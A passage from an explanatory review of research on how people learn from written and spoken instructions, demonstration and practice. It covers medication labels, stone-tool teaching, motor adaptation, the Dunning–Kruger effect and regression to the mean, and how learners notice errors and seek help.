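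A hospital survey in Gondar, Ethiopia, provides a rough check of the formula. In *Misunderstanding of dosing regimen instructions among patients with chronic diseases receiving polypharmacy*, 79% of 400 patients understood how much medicine to take, 61.5% understood how often, and 96% understood for how long. If these were independent, 47% would understand all three, which is two points below the 49% who the survey found had understood all of their dosage instructions. This comparison assumes that the 49% figure covers the same three things.

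Other groups do much better. *Health Literacy Level and Comprehension of Prescription and Nonprescription Drug Information* surveyed 375 people, 71% of whom had a college-level education, and found that they misunderstood only about 9% of prescription instructions and pictograms. The error rate for following written instructions depends on the wording, the scoring and the people tested.

### Catching mistakes

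People often notice and correct their mistakes, which the *p*ⁿ formula ignores. If someone corrects a share *c* of their mistakes, their chance of eventually getting a step right is *p* + (1 − *p*)*c*. With *p* = 0.9, correcting half of the mistakes raises this chance to 95% and the chance of completing ten steps correctly from 35% to 60%. Correcting four in five mistakes raises the chance of completing all ten steps correctly to 82%.

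This only works if people notice the mistake. In the inner-speech experiments, people saw an error message whenever they pressed the wrong key, and their error rates fell as they went on. Someone who takes an antacid with a medicine it interferes with may never notice anything wrong. AHRQ PSNet's *Literacy and misunderstanding prescription drug labels* (2011), a US health agency's summary, notes that the tablet-counting study did not directly test whether misunderstanding led to medication errors. Some patients may well have asked a pharmacist or a relative before taking anything.

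A second reader helps most when the two people make different mistakes, but even then both will often misunderstand a very unclear label. Only 14% of the best readers in the Louisiana study could explain the label about dairy products, antacids and iron. Two such readers working independently would both get it wrong 74% of the time (0.86²), and the second reader would help even less if the wording misled them both in the same way.

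Asking learners to repeat an instruction reveals whether they have misunderstood or forgotten it, but experiments on goal neglect show that people can repeat an instruction and still not follow it. Bhandari and Duncan had everyone repeat the rules before starting, and most people managed it at the first attempt, but some then ignored those rules for most of the task. The pattern of neglect developed over the first few trials and then settled, so a teacher would probably learn more from watching the learner's first few attempts than from hearing the instruction repeated. For a medicine, that could mean asking the patient to count out a day's tablets.

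Clearer layout may help some people. *The impact of textual elements on the comprehensibility of drug label instructions*, a systematic review, describes a pilot trial in which 76 hospital patients sorted five medicines into a pillbox for the day. Some had standard labels ("Take two twice daily"), while others had labels that listed each dose on its own line with a time of day. The new labels made no significant difference overall, but patients who said they found instructions hard to understand scored higher with them (10.0 compared with 8.4). In a trial this small, that subgroup's higher score could easily be due to chance.

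A checklist puts each step in front of people while they work, so they don't have to remember the whole procedure. This could help, since people in the noun experiments by Ruge and colleagues made fewer mistakes when they had nothing to memorise. But the rules people neglected in Duncan's experiments were often exceptions that applied only when a particular cue, such as a dot, appeared. A checklist can remind people to look for the cue, but they still have to notice it and change what they do.

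## What can an explanation convey, and what still takes demonstration or practice?

The experiments so far gave people little besides instructions. A teacher can usually demonstrate a task or let the learner practise it too, and several experiments have compared these methods directly. Verbal instruction works best when the learner needs a rule that the teacher can state. It helps much less with skills that depend on precise movement, and in one experiment people who followed a correct instruction gradually got worse.

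### Stated rules and practice with feedback

In *Instruction consisting of a rule and set of examples and nonexamples*, Williams and Roop (2025) taught students to recognise a made-up kind of figure. An example had to have a line joining two sides of a large triangle, a smaller triangle inside it, and a horizontal line filling the shape nearest to one corner. Nine other features, such as size and colour, could vary. In each trial, students saw four figures and touched the one they thought was an example, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

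Four students first watched a video about two and a half minutes long. It stated the three required features, then showed two examples that differed in every other way and three figures that each lacked exactly one required feature. In a test of 72 trials without feedback, three students made at most one mistake and the other made four.

Another four students practised first, for up to 216 trials. After each choice they learned whether they were right, and gained or lost ten cents. Two were still guessing at the end. One improved but stayed below 75% in the test that followed. The fourth got all the practised figures right but did worse on new ones, and so had probably memorised the old ones. All four got a perfect score after they then watched the video.

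The experiment had only eight students, and Williams and Roop did not assign them to the two groups at random. If they had, and if four of the eight would have succeeded with either method, all four would have landed in the video group by chance only once in 70 times. The result is therefore suggestive despite the small sample. But the practice was a hard way to learn, because the feedback didn't explain what was wrong with a figure and each figure had 12 features. Even a student who knew that exactly three of them mattered would have had 220 possible sets to consider. The video also combined a rule with well-chosen examples, so the experiment can't show how much the rule would have helped alone.

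### Passing a concept on in words

People can learn a concept from examples alone under better conditions. In *The First Crank of the Cultural Ratchet* (Chopra, Tessler and Goodman, 2019), about a hundred people each clicked on 50 drawings of plants or animals to find out which belonged to an invented species, defined by a hidden rule such as "purple petals or thorns". Participants could review the whole set for as long as they liked, and most of the features in the drawings had everyday names. They did better than chance on every concept.

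Each teacher then taught the concept to a student in an online chat, and teacher and student both labelled 50 new drawings. The students had seen no labelled examples, yet they were only 5.3 percentage points less accurate than their teachers. The useful part of the conversation also took 57 seconds less, on average, than the teacher's own study of the drawings. That difference probably exaggerates the efficiency of words, since the teachers had to click on every drawing even after they had worked out the rule.

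The students learned their teachers' mistakes too. On average, a student's answers differed from their own teacher's on 11.1 of the 50 drawings, and from those of other people who had taught the same concept on 13.5. Some teachers also failed to find the obvious word. One described bugs without wings as "like a worm", and another called thorns "sharp edge branches". Students could ask questions when an explanation was unclear, and the pairs exchanged more follow-up messages about the concepts (1,751) than unprompted explanations (1,012). Readers of written instructions can't ask questions, so the 5.3-point gap applies to explanation in conversation.

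### Telling compared with showing

*Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) compared words with demonstration in a two-player game. The learner had eight seconds to collect coloured shapes, some of which added a point and some of which subtracted one. Only the teacher could see the points. Between rounds, some teachers sent written messages, while others played the same round as the learner watched. After ten rounds, learners had to say which of the eight kinds of object were valuable.

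Explanation and demonstration both worked well for a simple rule, such as one based only on colour. Explanation worked better as the rules became more complex, as in "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes". Learners who watched a demonstration tended to infer a simpler rule than the real one. For example, someone who sees their teacher collect mostly triangles may conclude that every triangle is valuable. The same ambiguity misled the orangutan, but here 208 pairs of adults played, and the teachers were trying to help.

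In a follow-up experiment with 284 pairs, some teachers could see which objects were valuable but not their shape, colour or fill. They had to write messages such as "top left the top 2 are negative", which gave no information about the next round. Their learners learned much less, and even when the rule was simple, they scored fewer points than learners who had watched a demonstration.

Hiding the features hardly affected demonstrations, because in about three-quarters of them the demonstrator just collected as many points as possible, which doesn't require knowing what the valuable objects have in common. Demonstration may therefore be the better method for experts who perform a task well but can't say what they are responding to. However, learners still found complex rules hard to infer from watching.

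### Why descriptions last longer than instructions

A teacher who uses words still has to choose between an instruction, which says what to do, and a description, which says what is valuable. Sumers and colleagues measure the value of a message by the average reward it brings over *H* choices:

average reward = (1/*H*) × reward now + (1 − 1/*H*) × expected reward later

With only one choice, the second term disappears. As *H* grows, the learner's future choices dominate the average.

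Suppose that mushrooms are green (+2 points), red (0) or blue (−2), and also spotted (+1), plain (0) or striped (−1). A spotted red mushroom is then worth one point and a striped blue one −3. The learner is looking at a spotted red, a plain red and a spotted blue mushroom, and will later visit patches that each contain three different kinds chosen at random from the nine. The learner knows nothing except the teacher's one message, follows it literally, and guesses whenever it doesn't settle the matter. These are the expected total scores:

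| Number of choices | "Pick the spotted red one" | "Blue ones are worth −2" | "Green ones are worth +2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.46 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 2.43 | 2.57 |
| 10 | 3.25 | 9.18 | 11.57 |

The instruction is best when the learner makes only one choice, because it identifies the best mushroom in view. But only a third of later patches contain a spotted red mushroom, and the learner has to guess in the rest, so the instruction yields just 0.25 points per later choice. The message about green is useless in the first patch, but it yields 1.29 points per later choice because about 76% of patches contain a green mushroom. The warning about blue is best when the learner makes two choices, because it helps a little in both the first patch and later ones.

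People seem to know, without calculating, when to give an instruction and when to give a description. Sumers and colleagues asked 99 people to act as guides and send one message to each of 28 tourists. The guides favoured instructions for tourists who would visit only the patch in view, and descriptions for those who would go on to one or three unseen patches. They also often chose a true description when an exaggerated one would have earned the tourist more.

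To use a description, the learner has to recognise the features, know to add the points together, and work out the best choice. The example makes this look easy, but someone who couldn't tell a striped mushroom from a spotted one would be better off with a guide pointing at the right mushroom.

### Combining advice with experience

A good description still leaves much for the learner to find out from experience. Sumers and colleagues gave the guides' messages to a simulated learner that also learned from its own results. Without a message, it fell 12.1 points short of the best possible score over 25 choices. The shortfall was 10.2 points when it took messages literally and about 9.5 when it also took into account why a guide would have chosen that message. In the best case, advice therefore removed about a fifth of the shortfall.

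Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, found a larger benefit with real players. Their analysis covered 120 people, who each played five of ten simple video games in which every object was a coloured square. Players had to discover which squares were dangerous and how to win. Those with written advice from an earlier player typically needed 2.25 attempts, compared with four for those without it. People bring a good deal of existing knowledge to any video game, so these players weren't complete beginners.

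Advice helped most when the rules were hard to discover. In one game, players had to combine objects to create new ones, and those who knew this found the essential combinations much sooner. Warnings also prevented many deaths. But 11% of the messages contained errors. One player read a false warning that green blocks were dangerous and never touched them in the first three attempts, while other players touched them about five times over the same period. Bad advice can be especially hard to correct when it keeps the learner from gathering evidence against it.

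People gained little from advice in games that mainly tested fast reactions and precise control, such as shooting down attackers. They could know exactly what to do and still press the key too late. Colas and colleagues built a program that learned the games and described them to new players, and its messages helped about as much as messages written by people.

### Teaching people to make stone tools

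Stone toolmaking is a stricter test of verbal instruction because success depends on small details of a physical action. Early humans made sharp flakes by hitting one stone with another, near the edge and at a suitable angle. Morgan, Uomini and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language*, gave 184 students five minutes to learn this. The study compared five ways of learning, most of which added something to the one before.

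| What the learner had | Chance that a blow produced a usable flake | Total quality of flakes |
|---|---|---|
| Finished flakes to examine | 3% | 13.0 |
| A tutor to watch | 4% | 15.7 |
| A tutor who could slow down and adjust the learner's grip | 6% | 15.4 |
| The same, with gestures | 7% | 19.8 |
| The same, with gestures and speech | 10% | 23.6 |

These estimates are for students whose tutor was a trained experimenter. Even with every kind of help, nine in ten blows failed to produce a usable flake. Each student then taught the next in a chain, and by the fifth person performance was similar whichever teaching method the chain used. The tutors' explanations also got worse. Advice about the edge of the stone survived fairly well, but knowledge of the correct angle quickly disappeared. Morgan and colleagues suspect that time to practise between lessons would have preserved more.

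In this experiment, speech was always added to demonstration and gesture, so the results don't show what words can do alone. Cataldo, Migliano and Vinicius (2018), in *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language*, tested that with 71 students. Students given only spoken instruction averaged 3.3 usable flakes, compared with 5.8 for those taught by gesture and 4.3 for those with no teaching. The speech group did significantly worse than the gesture group on all four measures of skill and no better than the untaught group on any. Adding speech to gesture brought no clear benefit. The untaught group had only ten members, so their study may have missed a small effect of spoken instruction.

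Cataldo and colleagues also write that speech did not significantly improve on gesture in any of the six measures Morgan and colleagues used. But Morgan and colleagues report strong evidence of an advantage for speech across the six. Both could be right if speech helped a little on most measures and the benefit became clear only when the researchers considered them together.

The failure of speech alone fits the results of the two-player game, in which words worked only when the teacher could refer to features that the learner would recognise. A beginner who doesn't yet know that a stone's angle matters, or what a good angle looks like, can't do much with an instruction about it. Pointing at the right spot solves part of the problem. Students who received only speech made no better flakes than the untaught group, but on two of three questions they rated their teaching as more helpful than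 the untaught group rated theirs.

### A correct instruction that stops working

In *An Implicit Plan Overrides an Explicit Strategy during Visuomotor Adaptation*, Mazzoni and Krakauer (2006) found that practice can undo the effect of an instruction. Participants moved their wrists to send a cursor to one of eight targets spaced 45° apart in a ring. The experimenters then made the cursor veer 45° anticlockwise. After participants in one group had missed widely twice, the experimenters explained the veer to them and told them to cancel it by aiming at the next target clockwise.

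Errors fell to almost zero immediately, as you would expect from high first-attempt accuracy. But as people continued, the cursor drifted away from the correct target and towards the one they were aiming at. They found this frustrating, and none of them could explain it.

Mazzoni and Krakauer's explanation is that the brain compares where the cursor goes with where the person aimed. For people who followed the instruction, the cursor landed 45° away from their aim. The part of the brain that controls movement treated this gap as an error and gradually corrected it, although the cursor had hit the correct target. When the experimenters told them to drop the strategy and aim straight at the target, these people missed by only 19° instead of 45°, so they had adapted to the rotation without realising it. Over the first 24 movements, they adapted about as fast as a second group who had received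 no strategy.

Taylor and Ivry (2011), in *Flexible Cognitive Strategies during Motor Learning*, express this idea as an equation. In a simplified version, let *x* be the size of the unconscious correction in degrees. A person who keeps aiming 45° clockwise misses the correct target by *x*, and the gap between the cursor and the aim is 45 − *x*. If each movement removes a fixed share *b* of that gap, then after *n* movements:

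*x* = 45 × (1 − (1 − *b*)ⁿ)

With *b* = 0.02, a value from their simulations, the miss grows to about 17° after 24 movements and 36° after 80. It would eventually approach 45°, where the instruction would no longer help.

The drift in real people stopped far short of that. Taylor and Ivry had 30 people make 320 movements each. Practice at first made the strategy less accurate, but further practice helped people change their aim enough to bring their errors back down. The drift was also much smaller for people who had no neighbouring circle to aim at, perhaps because the brain had a less exact aim to compare with the cursor.

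Researchers still disagree about how deliberate strategy and unconscious adaptation interact. Mazzoni and Krakauer concluded that adaptation is independent of strategy. *Competition between parallel sensorimotor learning systems* argues that the two compete, because both respond to errors in the task. If so, a successful strategy should leave less error for adaptation to correct.

### From a stated rule to a fluent skill

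In *Human Performance* (1967), the psychologists Paul Fitts and Michael Posner give the best-known account of how people get from instructions to skill. They describe three overlapping stages. In the cognitive stage, learners work out what to do and often talk themselves through it. In the associative stage, they remove mistakes and link the steps together. In the autonomous stage, the skill needs little attention, so learners can do something else at the same time.

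John Anderson's *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill* (1982) proposes how practice turns instructions into skill. A learner first stores an instruction as declarative knowledge, meaning facts they can state. To use it, they must recall each fact and work out what it requires, which is slow and fills working memory. Practice turns the facts into "if this is the situation, do that" procedures, which run without the learner recalling the words. It also merges procedures that regularly follow each other.

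For example, Taylor and Ivry point out that a new driver needs the steps for changing gear in words, while an experienced driver no longer thinks about them. In Anderson's terms, the beginner recalls "press the clutch, move the lever, release the clutch" and carries out each step in turn, whereas for the experienced driver the sound of the engine sets off the whole sequence. An experienced driver who moves to a car with a stiffer clutch needs no new instruction, only a little time to adjust. Anderson's account also fits the finding that blocking inner speech harmed people's performance only during the first few uses of a new set of rules.

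This account fits the rotated cursor less well. Unconscious adaptation began as soon as people started moving and never used the words, so it can't have been a compiled version of the instruction. Deliberate aiming didn't fade with practice either. *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training* reports an experiment in which 12 people practised with a 45° rotation for an hour a day. On the fifth day they corrected for it almost perfectly, but about 31° of the correction still came from deliberate aiming and only 14° from unconscious adaptation. The split varied widely between people. Five hours is a short time to learn a skill, though, and aiming may have become quick and easy by then even though people could still report it.

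### Does a teenager learn to drive in 20 hours?

AI researchers often compare the millions of attempts that some machines need with the roughly 20 hours a teenager takes to learn to drive. Yann LeCun uses this figure in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). The comparison is a useful reminder of how little practice people need, but 20 hours underestimates how long learning to drive takes.

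The British driving agency says learners average about 45 hours of lessons plus 22 hours of private practice. California requires at least 50 hours of supervised practice for drivers under 18, including ten at night. A legal minimum is a policy decision and doesn't measure how quickly people learn. The British average is better evidence, though it also reflects how difficult the test is and how long people wait to take it.

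Drivers keep learning after they get their licence. Researchers for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety reported in 2011 that teenagers in North Carolina were about 50% more likely to crash in their first month of driving alone than after a year, and nearly twice as likely as after two years. Age can't explain much of a drop within one year. Some of it may come from changes in where and when teenagers drive, but much of it probably comes from experience with hazards that a supervisor used to spot for them.

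The saying that a teenager can learn to drive in 20 hours is more defensible if "learn to drive" means controlling a car on a quiet road. Many people can do that within 20 hours, and most of the instructions they need are short. Judging whether an approaching car will stop takes longer to learn, and "watch out for other drivers" conveys little to someone who hasn't yet seen many drivers make mistakes. The 20 hours also leave out the years a teenager has spent as a passenger, pedestrian and cyclist.

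### Can all know-how be put into words?

Philosophers have debated whether know-how is just knowledge of facts. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle argued that it is a different kind of knowledge, which people show in what they do. He reasoned that if acting intelligently always meant consulting a fact first, a person would also have to consult that fact intelligently, which would require consulting another fact, and so on without end. His examples include a wit who makes good jokes but can't state any rules for making them.

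Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a familiar face among thousands without being able to say how. In earlier work he described the physical rule for staying upright on a bicycle, which is to steer into a curve whose sharpness depends on the lean and the speed. Most cyclists have never heard of this rule, and learning it doesn't enable anyone to ride.

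Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defend the opposite view in *Knowing How* (2001). They argue that someone who knows how to ride a bicycle knows a fact, which is that some way of riding is a way for them to ride. They reject Ryle's regress because people constantly use facts without consulting them first. Someone who turns a doorknob acts on the knowledge that this opens the door, usually without thinking about it. They also point out that someone can know how to do something without being able to do it, as when a ski instructor knows how to do a stunt that she can't perform herself.

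The obvious objection to Stanley and Williamson is that a person can watch a cyclist, learn that "that is a way to ride", and still fall off. They reply that someone who knows how to ride must grasp this fact in a practical way, and that the onlooker doesn't. Critics say that this practical grasp is what Ryle called know-how. Either way, Stanley and Williamson don't need to claim that a lecture could teach someone to ride, because grasping a fact in a practical way may take practice.

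The rotated-cursor experiments create difficulties for both sides. Participants used a stated fact to succeed on their first attempt, which shows that facts can guide skilled movement directly. *Skilled Action and the Double Life of Intention*, a philosophy paper that draws on these experiments, notes that scientists increasingly see such conscious reasoning as important to this kind of learning. But participants also acquired a correction that they couldn't describe and didn't want. Stanley and Williamson could reply that this correction isn't knowledge. Their theory may then be right about know-how but still leave out much of what makes a movement accurate.

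## Do people recognise when they are not competent?

Learners can discover that they aren't up to a task by predicting failure before they start or by noticing mistakes as they work. People usually catch simple slips quickly, but they often fail to notice that they have misunderstood a rule. Their predictions of how well they will do on unfamiliar tasks are easily inflated. Asking for help takes more than recognising the need for it, and people don't reliably ask when they need to.

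Evidence about one of these abilities doesn't show whether people have the others. Some experiments test prediction by having people forecast their own scores. Participants in the Dunning–Kruger studies rated themselves after taking a test, so the results bear more on whether people notice their mistakes, although they are often cited as evidence about prediction.

### Predicting success after watching an expert

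In *Easier Seen Than Done*, Kardas and O'Brien (2018) showed people a few seconds of someone performing a skill well, either once or 20 times in a row. Viewers then predicted how well they would do on a single attempt. In two of the three experiments, they made the attempt themselves, but in the third, which used darts, a separate group of viewers made the throw.

| Skill (people analysed) | Predicted after 1 viewing | Predicted after 20 | Actual after 1 viewing | Actual after 20 |
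|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dart throw, points out of 100 (193) | 34 | 44 | 27 | 21 |
| Moonwalk, rated from 1 to 10 (100) | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Tracing a maze with reversed controls, % match (270) | 56 | 68 | 48 | 49 |

Repeated viewing raised every prediction but did not significantly change any performance. People who had watched the moonwalk only once were not overconfident, as they predicted their ratings quite accurately. Attempting the dance corrected some of the error. Afterwards, 58% of those who had watched 20 times thought they had done worse than they predicted, compared with 32% of those who had watched once.

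In one experiment, watching a trick repeatedly raised people's confidence more than reading the instructions for longer did. About a thousand people rated their chances of pulling a tablecloth out from under a set of dishes, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who watched the trick 20 times gave themselves 3.9, compared with 3.1 for those who watched it once. Reading the steps for a minute instead of five seconds made little difference (3.1 and 3.0). People who read nothing gave themselves about 2.5, so the instructions may have raised confidence a little. Nobody tried the trick, so it is unclear whether the readers' extra confidence was justified.

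Kardas and O'Brien think viewers learn what the steps look like but not how they feel. To test this, they had museum visitors watch someone juggle three bowling pins 20 times. Some visitors then held the pins for a minute without juggling, and their rating of how much they had learned fell from 3.1 to 2.2 out of 7. Ratings barely changed among visitors who instead wrote out the steps or read the pins' weight and dimensions.

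### Confidence about landing a plane

People's confidence can rise even when a video teaches them nothing. In *Trivially informative semantic context inflates people's confidence*, Jordan, Zajac and colleagues (2022) asked people to imagine being on a small plane whose pilot was incapacitated. Half first watched a silent, almost four-minute video of a landing, filmed from behind the pilots so that their hands were hidden. A retired airline pilot who had trained others called the video "100% useless".

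Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, their confidence that they could land the plane without dying. In the first experiment, with 198 people, the average was 38 with the video and 29 without it. In the second, with 582 people, the averages were 34 and 29. Both groups knew that landing a plane takes a great deal of expertise, rating the expertise needed at about 4.4 out of 5 in the first experiment.

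The video's effect is less robust than these averages suggest. In the second experiment, Jordan and colleagues varied the order of two questions. The video raised confidence by ten points when they first asked people about landing "without dying", but by less than one point when they first asked about landing as well as a pilot could. Thinking about a real pilot may have reminded people of what they lacked.

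It is also hard to say how overconfident these people were, since none of them had to land a plane. The pilot put a novice's chance of survival at 10–15%, but this is one man's estimate, and a confidence rating of 29 doesn't necessarily mean that someone thought they had a 29% chance. Many people did recognise that the task was beyond them, which the averages don't show. The most common answer in the first experiment was zero.

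### Overestimating one's understanding

People also overestimate how well they understand everyday devices. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. They wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of the items and rated their understanding again. They also answered a test question about each mechanism, read an expert's explanation and gave a final rating. Participants rated their understanding of a mechanism lower after trying to explain it.

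In three experiments with 240, 327 and 264 people, *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) found that explaining one item also lowered people's ratings of how well they understood a different one. Someone who had struggled to explain a zipper would then claim to know less about how snow forms, so discovering gaps while explaining can't be the only reason ratings fall. In the second experiment, some people copied out an irrelevant paragraph instead of explaining anything, and their ratings fell by about half as much. Part of the drop therefore comes from rating the same thing twice, and much of the rest may be a general loss of confidence rather than the discovery of a particular gap.

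This illusion is also less relevant to learning from instructions than it first appears, because Rozenblit and Keil found much less overestimation for procedures, such as cooking pasta, than for mechanisms. Meyers and colleagues likewise note that people don't lower their ratings of their own understanding after explaining how to make chocolate chip cookies. One explanation is that people confuse being able to use a device with knowing what happens inside it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a wireless speaker who asks "How does this work?" and wants to know which button to press, not how short-range radio works. A learner who follows a procedure correctly may therefore judge their grasp of the steps quite accurately but overestimate how well they could cope if the device broke.

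People have some sense of what they can't do. *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) points out that most people know they can't translate Slovenian proverbs or rebuild an eight-cylinder engine, because they have no idea how to start. The students in Pereg and Meiran's experiment also spent much longer studying four new pairings than two, which suggests that they could tell which task was harder. People seem to misjudge their ability mainly when a task looks familiar enough for them to imagine doing it. A learner's confidence after a demonstration is therefore a poor guide to whether they are ready.

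### The Dunning–Kruger result

Kruger and Dunning gave Cornell students four tests and then asked them to estimate their percentile, meaning the share of their fellow students they had surpassed. In the humour test, students rated 30 jokes, and their score depended on how closely they agreed with professional comedians. The other three tests covered logical reasoning and grammar. The table shows the results for the quarter of students who scored lowest.

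| Test (all students) | Actual percentile | Their estimate of their ability | Questions right | Questions they thought they got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour (65) | 12 | 58 | – | – |
| Logic, 20 questions (45) | 12 | 68 | 9.6 | 14.2 |
| Grammar, 20 questions (84) | 10 | 67 | 9.2 | 12.9 |
| Logic puzzles about cards, 10 questions (140) | 13 | 55 | 0.3 | 5.5 |

On every test, the lowest scorers thought they were above average. The highest scorers underestimated themselves, but by less than the lowest scorers overestimated themselves. On the first logic test, for example, the highest scorers were at the 86th percentile but put their ability at the 74th.

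Kruger and Dunning explained the low scorers' estimates as a "dual burden". Someone who doesn't know the rules of grammar will write bad sentences and fail to see what is wrong with them, because writing good sentences and spotting bad ones require the same knowledge. They thought the high scorers underestimated their own rank because they mistakenly believed that other students had done equally well. The best grammar students raised their estimates of their rank after marking five of their classmates' tests.

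### How noise produces the same graph

A test score is partly luck, and luck alone can produce much of this pattern. Suppose four students would each average 10 out of 20 over many similar tests. On one test, they score 7, 9, 11 and 13 because of luck. All four judge their ability perfectly and estimate that they got 10.

| Score | Estimate | Error | Estimate if everyone is optimistic by 2 | Error |
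|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10 | +3 | 12 | +5 |
| 9 | 10 | +1 | 12 | +3 |
| 11 | 10 | −1 | 12 | +1 |
| 13 | 10 | −3 | 12 | −1 |

The lowest scorer looks overconfident and the highest looks too modest, although they have the same insight into their own ability. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. People selected for an extreme score tend to be less extreme on any other measure, including their own estimate. If all four are also a little too optimistic, the lowest scorer's estimate is off by five points and the highest scorer's by one. Kruger and Dunning had argued that regression should make both groups equally wrong, so the much larger error among low scorers pointed to a psychological cause. But optimism shared by everyone explains the difference just as well.

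Real students differ in ability, but a similar argument applies if they have only a vague idea of where they rank. On average, students in the first logic test put their ability at the 66th percentile. If every student had given that answer, the lowest quarter would have overestimated themselves by 54 points and the highest quarter would have underestimated themselves by 20. The actual figures were 56 and 12. The students' estimates therefore contained very little information about their ability.

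These students overestimated how they compared with others more than they overestimated their own scores. On average, they thought they had answered 13.3 questions correctly, and they had answered 12.9. An article in Scientific American similarly attributes the graph to a better-than-average effect, since the lowest scorers believed they had beaten 62% of test-takers and the highest scorers 68%. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022) argue in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* that the limits of the scale also contribute, because someone at the bottom has almost no room to underestimate themselves.

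### What remains after removing the noise

Researchers can remove the effect of luck by measuring skill on one set of questions and self-assessment on another. A student who was unlucky on the first set will, on average, be no unluckier than anyone else on the second. In *Skill and self-knowledge*, McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) used this method with 151 students and graduates, most of them from the University of Edinburgh. Participants answered 48 two-choice visual puzzles, which measured their skill, and then 90 more. After each of the 90, they rated their confidence from 1 to 4, and at the end they estimated their total score and rank.

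The less skilled people were, the more they still overestimated their rank and their score (skill and overestimation correlated at −0.57 for rank and −0.43 for score), so luck in the test doesn't fully explain the pattern. McIntosh and colleagues used the ratings for individual puzzles to check whether poor insight explained the rest.

They used two measures from signal detection theory. The first, *d′*, is how well a person's answers distinguish the right solution from the wrong one. The second, meta-*d′*, is how well their confidence ratings distinguish their own right answers from their wrong ones, in the same units. Dividing the two gives a measure of efficiency:

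efficiency = meta-*d′* / *d′*

For example, a strong solver with a *d′* of 2 and a meta-*d′* of 1.6 has an efficiency of 0.8, and so does a weak solver with a *d′* of 1 and a meta-*d′* of 0.8. The strong solver is better at picking out their own mistakes, but both make equally good use of the information they have.

The results resembled this example. Weaker solvers were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but no less efficient. They were also less confident than stronger solvers. The weakest solvers were barely more confident when they got a puzzle right than the strongest solvers were when they got one wrong. In a statistical model that separated the possible causes, differences in performance accounted for the overestimation of rank, while differences in insight and confidence slightly reduced it.

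McIntosh and colleagues conclude that the famous graph is a statistical artefact that reveals little about self-insight. Their data are strong evidence against the popular idea that incompetent people are especially sure of themselves, at least for puzzles like these. *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* found little sign of the effect in a different kind of task. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a 2026 essay, notes that researchers still disagree about how much of the original result is due to regression. On either account, a practical problem remains, because people who do badly may well sense that they are doing badly and still be unable to say which of their answers are wrong.

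### Noticing a slip and noticing a misunderstanding

A slip is a failure to do what one intended, such as pressing the left-hand key when one knows that the answer is the right-hand key. People are very good at catching slips. In the 1960s, the psychologist Patrick Rabbitt found that people doing simple key-pressing tasks corrected most of their errors without feedback, and that these corrections were faster than their ordinary correct responses. Later researchers recorded a burst of electrical activity from the scalp that peaks within about a tenth of a second of a wrong key press. People can react this quickly because they already know the correct response and can compare it with what they just did.

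Someone who has misunderstood an instruction has no such standard, because what they do matches both their intention and the rule as they understand it. The card puzzles in Kruger and Dunning's last study illustrate this. Each puzzle showed four cards, such as A, 7, B and 4, and a rule, such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it must have an odd number on the other". Students had to say which cards they would turn over to test the rule. The answer is A and 4, because only a vowel paired with an even number breaks the rule. But a student who thinks the task is to find cards that fit the rule will choose A and 7, and can make the same mistake in puzzle after puzzle without any doubt.

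The lowest-scoring quarter of students got almost every puzzle wrong but thought they had got more than half right. Kruger and Dunning then gave a random half of all the students about ten minutes of training in how to solve such problems, while the rest did an unrelated task. Everyone then marked each of their original answers as right or wrong. Among the lowest scorers, the trained students marked an average of 9.3 out of 10 answers correctly, compared with 3.5 for the untrained students. The trained students also lowered their estimate of their own score from 5.3 to 1.0, while the untrained students raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3, slightly further from their actual score.

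Kruger and Dunning saw this as proof that the students had lacked insight. It also fits the view of McIntosh and colleagues, because anyone who learns the right method can use it to mark a test. Both accounts imply that people can't find these errors by checking more carefully, since they would be checking against the wrong rule. They need new information, such as feedback, a worked answer or a better explanation.

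People don't always use the knowledge they have. Jordan and colleagues describe experiments in which people answered the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" even though an earlier test showed they knew it was Noah and they had been told to answer only questions without errors. Goal neglect is a similar failure. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* notes that learners also seem particularly prone to overestimate their understanding when someone explains something to them.

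How well people notice their own errors therefore depends on the kind of error. A teacher can usually leave learners to catch their own slips, but has to look for misunderstandings, because a learner who has misunderstood will often report that everything is fine.

### Asking for help

To ask for help at the right time, a learner has to notice a problem, decide that help is worth the trouble and choose a useful source. Kardas and O'Brien asked 500 people which form of help they look for first when learning a skill. Watching others was the first choice of 63%, and 72% thought it was the most effective. In their experiments, watching others made people more confident without improving their first attempt. The survey asked about general habits, so it doesn't show whether people seek help when they need it.

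Records of what learners actually do are better evidence. In *Limitations of Student Control* (2000), Vincent Aleven and Kenneth Koedinger studied high-school students using a geometry program that offered hints on request. The students tended to wait a long time before asking for a hint, then ignore the general hints and focus on the most specific ones. They rarely opened the program's glossary. Some may have wanted to finish the exercise more than to understand it, so asking late doesn't always show that a student failed to notice they needed help.

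People ask questions more readily in some settings, such as the chat experiment by Chopra and colleagues, where a teacher was on hand, a test was coming, and follow-up messages were common. This suggests that novices will ask about a particular unclear word or feature when asking is easy, but it doesn't show that they ask about things they have misunderstood without realising it.

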